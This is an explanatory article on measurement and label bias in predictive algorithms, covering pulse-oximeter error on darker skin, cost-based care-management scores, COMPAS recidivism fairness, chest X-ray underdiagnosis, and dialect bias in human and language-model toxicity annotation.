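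The pulse oximeter, a clip usually worn on a finger, is the best-studied case. It estimates what percentage of the haemoglobin in the arteries is carrying oxygen. The more accurate method is to analyse blood from an artery, which means a needle and a wait. Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues (2023), in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, explain how the device works:

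1. One light-emitting diode (LED) shines red light with a wavelength of about 660 nanometres through the finger, and another shines infrared light of about 940. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red light than haemoglobin with oxygen, and less of the infrared.
2. Each heartbeat pushes more arterial blood into the finger, so slightly less light gets through. The pulsing part of the signal therefore comes from arterial blood, while skin, bone and veins affect the steady part.
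3. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part by the steady part. It then divides the red result by the infrared result to get a ratio, R.
4. A table or formula converts R into a saturation, for example saturation = C₁ − C₂ × R. Manufacturers find the constants by comparing R with blood samples from volunteers.

If saturation is calculated as 110 − 25R, with constants chosen for illustration, an R of 0.80 gives 90% and an R of 0.72 gives 92%, so a 10% error in R is enough to produce the offset in the example.

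The division in step 3 is supposed to remove the effect of skin colour. If melanin, the pigment in skin, blocked half the red light, the pulsing and steady parts would both halve and R would stay the same. But this works only if each LED emits a single wavelength. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) point out in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* that real LEDs typically emit a band more than 20 nanometres wide. Melanin absorbs more of the shorter wavelengths in that band, so the red light that reaches the blood is shifted towards longer wavelengths, which haemoglobin absorbs more similarly with and without oxygen. As a result, R falls and the reading rises. The constants suit light skin because about 85% of the usual calibration volunteers have light skin.

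Al-Halawani and colleagues emphasise that melanin also changes how light scatters and how far it travels, while the conversion table assumes that the ratio of the two colours' path lengths is the same in everybody. Expert advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded in 2022 that other factors, such as poor blood flow, also explain part of the gap. How much each contributes in actual patients is still unclear.

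### Hidden low oxygen in hospital patients

Researchers can check oximeters in ordinary care by finding patients who had a reading and an arterial blood sample within minutes of each other. Most count a case as hidden low oxygen (occult hypoxaemia) if the reading is at least 92% but the sample shows less than 88%. They usually report the share of patients with normal readings whose blood samples showed low oxygen. This share depends partly on how common low oxygen is in the group, and it differs from the false negative rate, which is the share of patients with low oxygen who had normal readings.

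Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022), in *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, collected 30,039 pairs of oximeter readings and blood samples from general wards of the US Veterans Health Administration. When the oximeter reading was normal, the blood sample showed low oxygen 15.6% of the time in white patients and 19.6% of the time in Black patients. The gap was 4 percentage points after adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses and diagnosis, and a similar 4.6 points when the reading and sample were taken within two minutes of each other. The average difference between reading and sample is more direct evidence about the device. On average, readings were too high by 2.3 points in white patients and 4.0 points in Black patients.

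They also estimate that the worse performance hid 573,000 additional instances of low oxygen in Black veterans over seven years. That figure is much less reliable, because only about one normal reading in 2,250 had a matching blood sample. Doctors tend to order samples when they suspect a problem, so low oxygen was probably rarer among the other readings.

Children show the same pattern. Andrist, Nuppnau and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, used 9,023 pairs of measurements from 1,061 children and found that low oxygen went undetected in 9.6% of normal readings for Black children and 5.8% for white children. Readings were too high by an average of 4.3 points for Black children and 3.5 for white children, with an SD of 5.0 in both groups. The gap was concentrated near the threshold, as expected from an offset. Low oxygen went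 undetected in 29.3% of readings of 92–96% for Black children and 13.4% for white children, but above 96% the rates were nearly equal, at 2.6% and 2.5%. All the children came from one hospital and most were probably critically ill. The Black children also needed more help with breathing, though adjusting for severity of illness did not remove the gap.

In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, Parr, Beech and colleagues (2024) combined 15 studies with 732,505 pairs of readings. Hidden low oxygen was 1.67 times as common in Black patients as in white patients when the studies counted patients, and 2.31 times when they counted readings. Every study had a moderate risk of bias, none covered outpatients, and all used self-reported race, which is only a rough guide to skin colour. In *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment*,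 Aoki, Barrant and colleagues (2023) report significantly higher readings for darker-skinned patients with low oxygen in eight of ten studies. One study that saw no trend was too small to detect one.

Benner and colleagues used the review's pooled errors to calculate the chance that a patient with a given reading has hidden low oxygen. On average, readings were 1.16 points too high for Black patients and 0.44 for white patients, with SDs of 4.48 and 3.80. At a reading of 94%, these errors imply a 14% chance for a Black patient and 7% for a white patient. Under the same formula, if white patients had the larger average error but kept their own SD, their 7% would rise to about 10%. If they had the larger SD but kept their own average error, it would rise to about 11%. The larger random error therefore matters here about as much as the larger average error.

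### From a biased reading to a biased score

Many hospital models and severity scores use oxygen readings, but direct measurements of how much the offset changes their outputs are hard to find. The effect has to be estimated from related studies and some arithmetic.

*Early prediction of respiratory failure in the intensive care unit* (2021) describes a neural network that estimates the pressure of oxygen in the arteries. The developers trained it on oxygen saturations from 147,210 blood samples. Such samples aren't available continuously, so in use they give it oximeter readings instead. The network couldn't learn from its training data how the two differ, so any difference between a patient's oximeter reading and blood saturation carries over into its estimate.

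By a standard formula, a blood oxygen saturation of 90% corresponds to an oxygen pressure of about 59 mmHg, and 92% to about 64 mmHg. Doctors grade lung failure by dividing this pressure by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, and a result of 200 or less usually counts as moderate rather than mild. For a patient breathing 30% oxygen, a saturation reading of 92% when the true value is 90% raises the result from about 196 to 213, so a moderate case looks mild.

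*Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* (2022) estimates the same pressure from oximeter readings and reports errors by race. The neural network's typical error was 88.7 for Black patients and 84.6 for white patients, a gap of about 5%. An older formula had larger errors, but they were nearly equal for the two groups (117.4 and 117.7). These figures measure the size of the errors, not their direction, so they can't show whether the model makes Black patients look healthier than they are.

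A model may also infer a patient's group from the measurement error. In *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), researchers trained models to guess patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. The score was how often a model correctly ranked two patients from different groups, so random guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.72 with oximeter readings and 0.60 with saturation measured through a line in an artery. Leaving race out of the data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model treats everyone's readings alike.

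The direction of error in one input does not tell us the direction of error in the whole score. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, studied 95,549 intensive-care patients and found that SOFA, a score for organ failure, overestimated Black patients' risk of death, although an oximeter that reads too high should make them look less ill. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 patients in which SOFA and two other scores did the same. SOFA adds up points for six organ systems, so other inputs can outweigh the oxygen reading. Correcting only the oximeter might make the total less accurate for Black patients by raising a score that is already too high.

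### When the test was never done

A feature can also be wrong because nobody took the measurement. Suppose a model uses the feature "a blood sample has shown low oxygen", and patients without a sample get a "no". In each of two equally large groups, 20% of patients have low oxygen. Doctors take samples from half of the patients with low oxygen in group 1 but only 30% of them in group 2.

| Per 100 patients | Group 1 | Group 2 |
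|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen, recorded as "yes" | 10 | 6 |
| Low oxygen, recorded as "no" | 10 | 14 |
| Normal oxygen, recorded as "no" | 80 | 80 |
| Chance of low oxygen given a "no" | 10/90 = 11% | 14/94 = 15% |

A "no" implies a different risk in each group, but a model that ignores group membership assigns a 13% risk to a "no" in either group, which is too low for group 2. Recording "not tested" separately from "tested and normal" would help, although "not tested" can also mean something different in each group if doctors use different standards for ordering the test.

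The Veterans study found a smaller difference of this kind. White patients had 1.7 blood-sample readings per 1,000 monitored days and Black patients had 1.5, or about 12% fewer. In the example, a shortfall of that size would raise group 2's risk given a "no" only from 11% to 12%. Part of the difference may reflect medical need, since chronic lung disease was more common among the white patients who had samples (57% against 43%). But the two faults can be connected, because an oximeter that reads too high gives a doctor less reason to order the blood test that would reveal the error.

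How often staff take a measurement matters less for routine vital signs. *Bias in vital signs?* found that measurement frequency alone was a weak predictor of ethnicity, with a score of 0.57.

### Which repairs work

The table shows the invented alarm again, with an offset of 0 for group 1 and +2 for group 2. Missed patients have a true saturation of 90, and false alarms are for patients with a true saturation of 94, who should not set off the alarm.

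| Change | Missed, group 1 | Missed, group 2 | False alarms, group 1 | False alarms, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: one reading, alarm below 92 | 16% | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| Average of four independent readings | 2% | 50% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| A device with half the offset | 16% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Alarm below 94 for group 2 only | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Alarm below 94 for everyone | 2% | 16% | 50% | 16% |

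Averaging four readings halves the random error but does not change the offset, so here it widens the gap. Training a model on more patients measured with the same device has the same limitation, because all their readings contain the offset.

Repeated readings can still help both groups, because real patients are not all two points from the threshold and the pooled offsets are small compared with the random error. Benner and colleagues cite a study in which using several readings instead of one cut the rate of hidden low oxygen from 3.6% to 1.2% in white patients and from 6.2% to 1.8% in Black patients.

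A better device can reduce the bias at its source. Aoki and colleagues describe a laboratory comparison at true saturations of 60–70%, where the gap between dark- and light-skinned people was 1.4 points for one oximeter and more than 4 points for two others. Benner and colleagues propose light sources with a single wavelength and predict that these would cut cases of hidden low oxygen by 83% in Black patients and 65% in white patients. They did not test such a device. They based the prediction on a straight line drawn through the average errors of two groups and extended to skin without melanin, using melanin measurements from other people.

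Benner and colleagues argue that calibrating pulse oximeters mainly on dark-skinned volunteers would shift the error to light-skinned people, who would then get readings that are too low and more false alarms. Separate thresholds avoid this. In *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021) arrived at thresholds of 96% for Black patients and 93% for white patients to keep the risk of hidden low oxygen below 10%.

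But a correction by race works only as well as race predicts the error. Suppose half of group 2 has an offset of +4 and the other half has none, so the group's average offset is +2. After the hospital subtracts 2 from every reading in the group, the alarm still misses 50% of patients in the first half whose true saturation is 90, and it sounds falsely for 50% of patients in the second half whose true saturation is 94. Correcting by skin colour measured at the finger should do better, though it cannot remove the variation that Parr and colleagues found within individual patients.

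The remaining option is to take a second measurement by another method. A blood sample shows the oximeter's error for that patient at that moment, but the error may differ in later readings. Valbuena and colleagues checked this on 3,016 patient-days, each with two pairs of oximeter and blood readings. For white patients whose first pair matched closely, a later oximeter reading of 92% missed low oxygen 2.7% of the time, compared with 32% if the first oximeter reading had been far too high. For Black patients, the figure after a close match was 12.9%, but its confidence interval ran from below zero to 29%, which is too uncertain to justify skipping the next blood sample.

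### The FDA's unfinished guidance

US manufacturers need FDA clearance to sell a medical oximeter, and since 2013 the agency has recommended testing on people with a range of skin colours. According to the trade magazine Sleep Review, a study of clearance summaries found that only 25% of those since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. A manufacturer may have done such tests without mentioning them, but buyers could not tell from the summary.

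In January 2025 the agency proposed stricter tests. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends at least 150 healthy volunteers and 3,000 pairs of readings and blood samples, with at least a quarter of the volunteers in each of three bands of a skin-tone scale. The overall error should be below 3%, by this measure:

overall error = √(average error² + SD²)

This limit alone would not protect patients from an offset. A device with an offset of 2 and an SD of 2 passes with an overall error of 2.8%, although it misses half the patients in the example. The same caution applies to advertised figures. For example, Pennic (2026) reports in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* that a Philips sensor the agency cleared in July 2026 is advertised as having a 1.6% error "across diverse skin tones".

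The draft therefore also requires the average error to differ between skin-tone bands by less than 1.5 points for true saturations above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points for those between 70% and 85%. This test is the more useful one, but it is fairly loose. In the alarm example, a difference of 1.4 points would pass, yet the alarm would still miss 38% of group 2's patients, compared with 16% of group 1's. The average gap in Benner and colleagues' hospital figures, 0.72 points, is well within the limit, although results from sick patients and healthy volunteers aren't directly comparable.

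The guidance is still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finalising it a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, to be published if resources permit. The FDA's news page, *CDRH New* (2026), listed no final version by 25 November 2026.

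## Label bias in recorded outcomes

A better oximeter improves a model's inputs, but the model can still fail one group if the labels it learns from are wrong for that group. Those labels usually come from an institution's records. A medical bill exists because a patient felt ill, got an appointment and received treatment. An arrest record exists because somebody reported an offence or an officer saw one, and police then found a suspect. A recorded diagnosis requires a doctor to order a test, interpret it and enter a code. Any of these steps can happen less often for one group, even among equally ill or equally guilty people. According to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, clinicians' judgement and limited resources can influence recorded diagnoses, so two groups with the same rate of disease can have different rates of diagnosis.

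### When a quarter of the cases go unrecorded

Suppose a hospital's records are right about everybody in group A, but a random quarter of the ill people in group B appear in them as healthy. Write r for a person's true risk of illness given the features, P(Y = 1 | X). A model that can tell the groups apart and has unlimited data will learn the recorded risk:

group A: P(Y* = 1 | X) = r

group B: P(Y* = 1 | X) = 0.75 × r

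If the hospital treats everyone with an output of at least 0.5, a member of group B needs a true risk of at least 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 to be treated. The hospital therefore treats people in group A whose true risk is between 0.5 and 0.67, but not people in group B with the same risk.

Among 1,000 members of group B with a true risk of 60%, 600 are ill but only 450 are recorded as ill, so the model estimates each person's risk at 45%. An auditor who compares these estimates with the records will find the model perfectly calibrated, even though the hospital treats none of the 600 people who are ill.

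Records can also list healthy people as ill. If m is the share of ill people recorded as healthy, and q is the share of healthy people recorded as ill, then

recorded risk = (1 − m) × r + q × (1 − r)

Label bias means that m or q differs between groups. If the records missed a quarter of the cases in both groups, every output would be too low, but patients would still be ranked correctly, and a programme with a fixed number of places would pick the right people. If the records missed only group B's cases, its members would rank below equally ill members of group A.

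Giving a model each patient's group can help when the oximeter is biased, but it does harm when the labels are biased, because the model learns that group B has fewer recorded cases. If the groups were the same size and the model couldn't tell them apart, it would output 0.875 × r for any patient with true risk r, so patients in both groups would need a true risk of about 0.57 to get an output of 0.5. In practice, the model can often infer the group from other features.

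### Health-care cost as a label for need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used. They had its inputs, outputs and training label, all of which outsiders rarely see, and data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

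The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical costs for the following year from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm's score was badly miscalibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The score was close to calibrated for cost, which the developers had trained the algorithm to predict. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541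 and $34,059.

The difference arises because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients' average cost was $8,442, so the shortfall is roughly 18%, a factor of about 0.82 instead of the 0.75 in the invented example. Less of the money went on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so lack of insurance can't be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the reasons may include unequal treatment by doctors, distrust, and barriers such as transport, work and childcare. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

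To estimate how much this affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The often-quoted 46.5% does not estimate what a better algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year being predicted and never replaced a healthier white patient with a sicker white one.

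Their experiment with labels is a better guide. They trained three new models on the same patients and features, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
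| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors' judgement had a much smaller effect. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each score level, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each level.

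The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace the label with an index combining health and cost, leaving the sample, features and training process unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Because only the label changed, this is unusually good evidence that the label caused most of the gap.

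One manufacturer repaired its algorithm, but Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms remained in use and that many developers of cost predictors claimed to predict "health risks" or "health needs". Obermeyer (2025), in *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, told a House committee that proper evaluation on new, representative data can catch racial bias. Whether an evaluation catches it depends on the outcome used, since the algorithm he studied would have passed a test of how well it predicted cost. His 2024 proposal addresses this by requiring developers to be open about what their algorithms predict. He discussed the industry's progress again in June 2026 in the KFF podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026).

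### Arrest as a label for crime

Health researchers can compare cost with blood tests and diagnoses, but criminal justice has no similar check. Northpointe's COMPAS program scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and officials in several states use such scores when deciding on bail or sentences. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with records of who was charged with a new crime within two years, the same benchmark Northpointe used.

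These are the results when a medium or high score counts as a flag:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people rearrested | 63% | 59% |

Angwin and colleagues emphasised the first two rows. Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been flagged, and white defendants who were rearrested had more often been rated low risk than Black defendants who were. The last row comes from ProPublica's methods article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), and became the basis of Northpointe's defence. The company's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the charge of racial bias on the grounds that COMPAS has "predictive parity", meaning that a flag indicates about the same chance of rearrest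 whatever the defendant's race. This is calibration applied to a yes-or-no answer.

Both sides' figures can be right at once. Let p be a group's recorded rearrest rate, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the share of its flagged members who are rearrested. Of the whole group, a share p × (1 − FNR) is correctly flagged. For each of these people there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged ones. Dividing by the share not rearrested, 1 − p, gives

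FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The figures in the table imply that p was about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If Northpointe built a new version with a PPV of 61% and a false negative rate of 37% in both groups, the false positive rate would still be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. All three measures can be equal only if p is the same in both groups or the program makes no mistakes. The choice between them depends on which errors matter most, and to whom. A defendant who will stay out of trouble has most reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge reading a score wants it to mean the same thing for everyone.

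The argument depends on p, which comes from the records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake ProPublica made in assembling its data, which left too many reoffenders in the sample. The two-year reoffending rate was 45.1% in ProPublica's data and 36.2% after a correction. The sampling depended on the outcome, as it did for the cough patients in group B. The mistake changes the share of flagged people who reoffend, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same recorded outcome.

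Labels can still be biased after the sample is corrected. Police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans, according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). Arrests in those neighbourhoods can also steer later patrols, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose that 51% of both Black and white defendants in Broward County really reoffended, but police caught all the Black reoffenders and only 39 of every 51 white ones. Suppose also that COMPAS flagged the uncaught white reoffenders as often as the caught ones. The true false positive rate for white defendants would then be 16% instead of 23%, so the gap between the groups would be larger than ProPublica reported. And 77% of flagged white defendants would have reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants, so the parity that Northpointe reported would disappear.

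These assumptions are invented, and different ones would give different results. If police solved fewer crimes in Black neighbourhoods, for example, the corrections would be reversed. Arrest records alone can't show which assumptions are closer to the truth, so both sides' figures measure how well COMPAS predicts rearrest. Neither side showed how well it predicts crime for either group.

### Outcomes known only for people someone tested

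Sometimes the recorded outcomes are correct but exist only for some people. A hospital learns whether a patient has a blocked artery only if a doctor orders the test, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Researchers call these selective labels. The features are available for everyone, so the developer has to decide how to handle the people whose outcomes are unknown.

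In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B come to hospital with chest pain and identical records, and 100 in each group have a blocked artery. Doctors decide whom to test partly by signs that aren't in the records, such as how pale a patient looks, and they test fewer people in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a blocked artery | 100 | 100 |
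| Tested | 400 | 200 |
| Blocked arteries found | 80 | 50 |
| Risk if "not tested" counts as healthy | 80/1,000 = 8% | 50/1,000 = 5% |
| Risk if untested patients are left out | 80/400 = 20% | 50/200 = 25% |

The true risk is 10% in both groups. Group B looks less ill than group A if the developer counts untested patients as healthy, and more ill if the developer leaves them out. A developer could therefore reverse the direction of the bias with a choice that may seem like routine data cleaning.

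Weighting the tested patients by their features won't fix this, because tested and untested patients have the same recorded features. The hospital needs to test some people its doctors would not have tested. If it tested a random fifth of them, it would expect to find 4 blocked arteries among 120 patients in group A and 10 among 160 in group B. Multiplying by five gives 20 and 50 missed cases, and adding the 80 and 50 already found brings both groups to 100. When such tests are too risky or expensive, researchers can look for later heart attacks among untested patients, although a heart attack also goes unrecorded if the patient never returns to a hospital that the data covers.

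Real differences in testing may have similar effects. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care* describes research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which found that ordering blood tests such as lactate unequally can bias prediction models. Doctors use lactate to judge how severe sepsis is, so a patient without the test may also lack the label.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

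If the labels used for testing are uncertain, researchers can disagree about whether a model is biased. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes tests of neural networks trained on large public collections of X-rays from American hospitals. Software had produced the labels by converting radiologists' written reports into a list of findings or "no finding". A patient counted as underdiagnosed if the label listed a finding but the model predicted "no finding". This happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and patients insured through Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. It was more common still where these groups overlapped, for example among Hispanic women.

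A triage system with this fault would send some ill patients to the back of the queue. But Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the measured gaps did not establish that the models were at fault. The groups differed in other ways, such as how common each disease was, and their rates of label error may have differed too.

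Label errors could make a model's underdiagnosis rate look much higher in one group than in another, even if the model is equally accurate for both. Suppose a model misses 10% of ill people and flags 10% of healthy people in each group. In group A, everyone with a recorded finding is ill, so the measured underdiagnosis rate is 10%. In group B, the software misread some reports, and 20 of every 100 people with a recorded finding are healthy. The model predicts "no finding" for 8 of the 80 ill people and, correctly, for 18 of the 20 healthy ones, so the measured rate is 26%.

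Label errors can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose radiologists overlooked disease in 50 of 200 ill people in group B, and a model trained on their reports misses the same 50 plus 15 of the other 150. Its true underdiagnosis rate is 65/200 = 32.5%, but an auditor using the reports counts those 50 as healthy and measures 15/150 = 10%.

Bernhardt and colleagues are therefore right that the study could not separate faults in the models from faults in the data. But the models may still have been unfair, and the real gap could be larger than the measured one. To measure the real gap, researchers would need labels that don't depend on the original reports, such as CT scans or new readings by several radiologists who don't know the patient's group.

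### Choosing a better label, or correcting the old one

The care-management study suggests replacing a poor proxy label with one closer to the outcome of interest. But the new label may have the same fault to a lesser degree. A chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients in the study, although sicker, averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.9 for white patients. Some of the Black patients' conditions probably went undiagnosed. If so, the 84% improvement leaves out illnesses that neither label captured.

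Developers can compare candidate labels before paying for a full data set. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method called AEquity, which compares how easily a model can learn each label for each group. Its developers tested it on health-care costs, using 1,024 patients, half Black and half white. They report that with only 3% of the available data, the method could identify which of total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions would produce the least bias. AEquity can therefore give an early warning, but it can only choose among labels already recorded. It can also miss bias when two groups' labels are equally easy to learn but wrong by different amounts.

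When no better label exists, removing features can help. In the COMPAS setting, imagine two people who each have a 40% chance of reoffending. Police catch 75% of reoffenders in one person's neighbourhood and 50% in the other's. A model that uses neighbourhood as a feature gives them arrest risks of 30% and 20%. Without that feature, and with equal numbers of people in each neighbourhood, the model gives both 25%. It now predicts arrest less accurately, but it scores the two people equally, which matches their equal chance of reoffending. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* develops this argument and applies it to choosing patients for care management. But a developer who tests each feature by how well it predicts the recorded label will keep the features that should be removed.

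Other methods try to undo the errors in the labels. With *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), a developer writes down assumptions about how the labels became biased. In a loan example, lenders wrongly give some members of one group a negative label, and random mistakes affect everyone's labels. During training, the model estimates the unbiased label, and the program applies the assumed errors to that estimate and compares the result with the recorded label. After training, the developer uses the model's estimate without applying the errors. For the hospital at the start of this section, this amounts to dividing group B's recorded risk by 0.75.

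Dividing the recorded risk by 0.75 gives the true risk only if the records capture 75% of cases. A recorded risk of 45% means a true risk of 50% if the records miss 10% of cases, and 75% if they miss 40%. The recorded labels are consistent with either assumption, so a good fit to them does not show that the developer chose the right one.

*GFLC* (2025) instead changes suspicious labels before training, using the labels of similar people and a preference for similar rates of positive labels across groups. This suits cases where the groups' true rates are the same. If one group really has more disease, equalising the rates would erase real cases or invent false ones. *GFLC* also notes that label errors can make some fairness methods produce more biased models than ordinary training does.

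It is often possible to measure how many cases the records miss instead of guessing. Among the 1,000 members of group B with a true risk of 60%, the records list 550 as healthy, and 150 of these are ill. If the hospital re-examined a random 200 of the 550, it would expect to find about 55 ill people. From this it could estimate the share of cases missing from its records at 25%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A court cannot check in the same way whether people whom police did not arrest have committed a crime. Researchers can ask them in confidential surveys, but the answers may be dishonest, and more so in some groups than in others.

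## Label bias from human and automatic annotation

Institutions record bills, arrests and diagnoses in the course of their work, but no institution routinely records whether a message is offensive, exactly where a tumour ends or which of two chatbot answers is better. Developers therefore pay people to supply these labels or generate them with another program. Either source can be wrong more often for one group than for another.

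### How a vote removes a minority reading

An annotation job usually has four steps:

1. The developer recruits annotators, who may be specialists but are often crowdworkers from an online platform.
2. The developer writes instructions that define the labels.
3. Each annotator judges a set of items, often without knowing who wrote a message or to whom.
4. Several annotators judge each item, and the developer keeps the majority's answer.

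In a hypothetical example, five annotators judge three messages. The first message comes from members of a group that the third message targets, and only one annotator speaks that group's dialect.

| Message | Four outsiders | Dialect speaker | Majority label | Votes for "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly greeting in the dialect | 3 offensive, 1 not | Not | Offensive | 60% |
| Plain insult | 4 offensive | Offensive | Offensive | 100% |
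| Veiled slight against the dialect's speakers | 1 offensive, 3 not | Offensive | Not offensive | 40% |

A model trained on the majority labels will learn to flag dialect speakers' friendly messages and let through slights against them. If the platform also rates annotators by how often they agree with the majority, the annotator who speaks the dialect scores one out of three and may get no more work.

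Hiring more annotators from the same pool makes this worse. Suppose a fifth of the pool speaks the dialect, and 10% of speakers and 70% of non-speakers would call the greeting offensive. Then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 70% = 58% of the pool would call it offensive. A majority of five random annotators will call it offensive about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 95% of the time.

### Toxicity labels and African American English

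In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two sets of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that crowdworkers had labelled for hate speech and other abuse. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the first set (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

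A classifier trained on the first set wrongly flagged 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. Yet its accuracy was higher on the African American English tweets (94.3% against 87.5%), presumably because annotators had labelled so many of them offensive. All these figures measure the classifier against the crowdworkers' labels, so, as with the chest X-rays, they miss any errors it shares with those labels. The true false positive rate may therefore be even higher than 46.3%.

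The correlations alone don't show that the labels were wrong. The first set's creators had searched Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech, which may have found unusually abusive tweets in one of the dialects. Sap and colleagues got better evidence from an experiment in which new annotators judged 1,351 tweets, with five people per tweet in each version of the task. With no hint about the author, annotators said 42.5% of the time that a tweet in African American English could offend somebody. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect and to 30.1% when they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race. The wording of the question also mattered, since annotators without a hint said only 26.9% of the time that such a tweet offended them personally. The experiment doesn't show which answers were right, since some annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming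 prejudiced.

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and posts in African American English as more racist (0.09). The first correlation accounts for about a third of the variation between annotators and the second for less than 1%. In a follow-up with 571 posts, some containing slurs, conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

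Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. Recruiting annotators by race may therefore correct those labels less than expected, although only about 80 of the 641 participants were Black.

### Newer classifiers and language models

The dialect gap persists. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, gave text in African American English toxicity scores that were, on average, 1.8 times those of text in standard English.

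Many researchers and companies now use general language models as annotators. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 messages in both dialects with the same content and asked 19 models whether each was toxic. Eighteen models answered yes more often for the African American English version, and the average difference across all 19 was 9 percentage points. For 15 self-introductions, the models judged the writer worth hiring 31 percentage points less often when the text was in African American English. An audit that varied only names would have missed this, because all 19 models slightly favoured applicants with Black names.

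Opposite biases among human annotators can partly cancel out, but when nearly all the models used for annotation share a bias, a vote among them preserves it.

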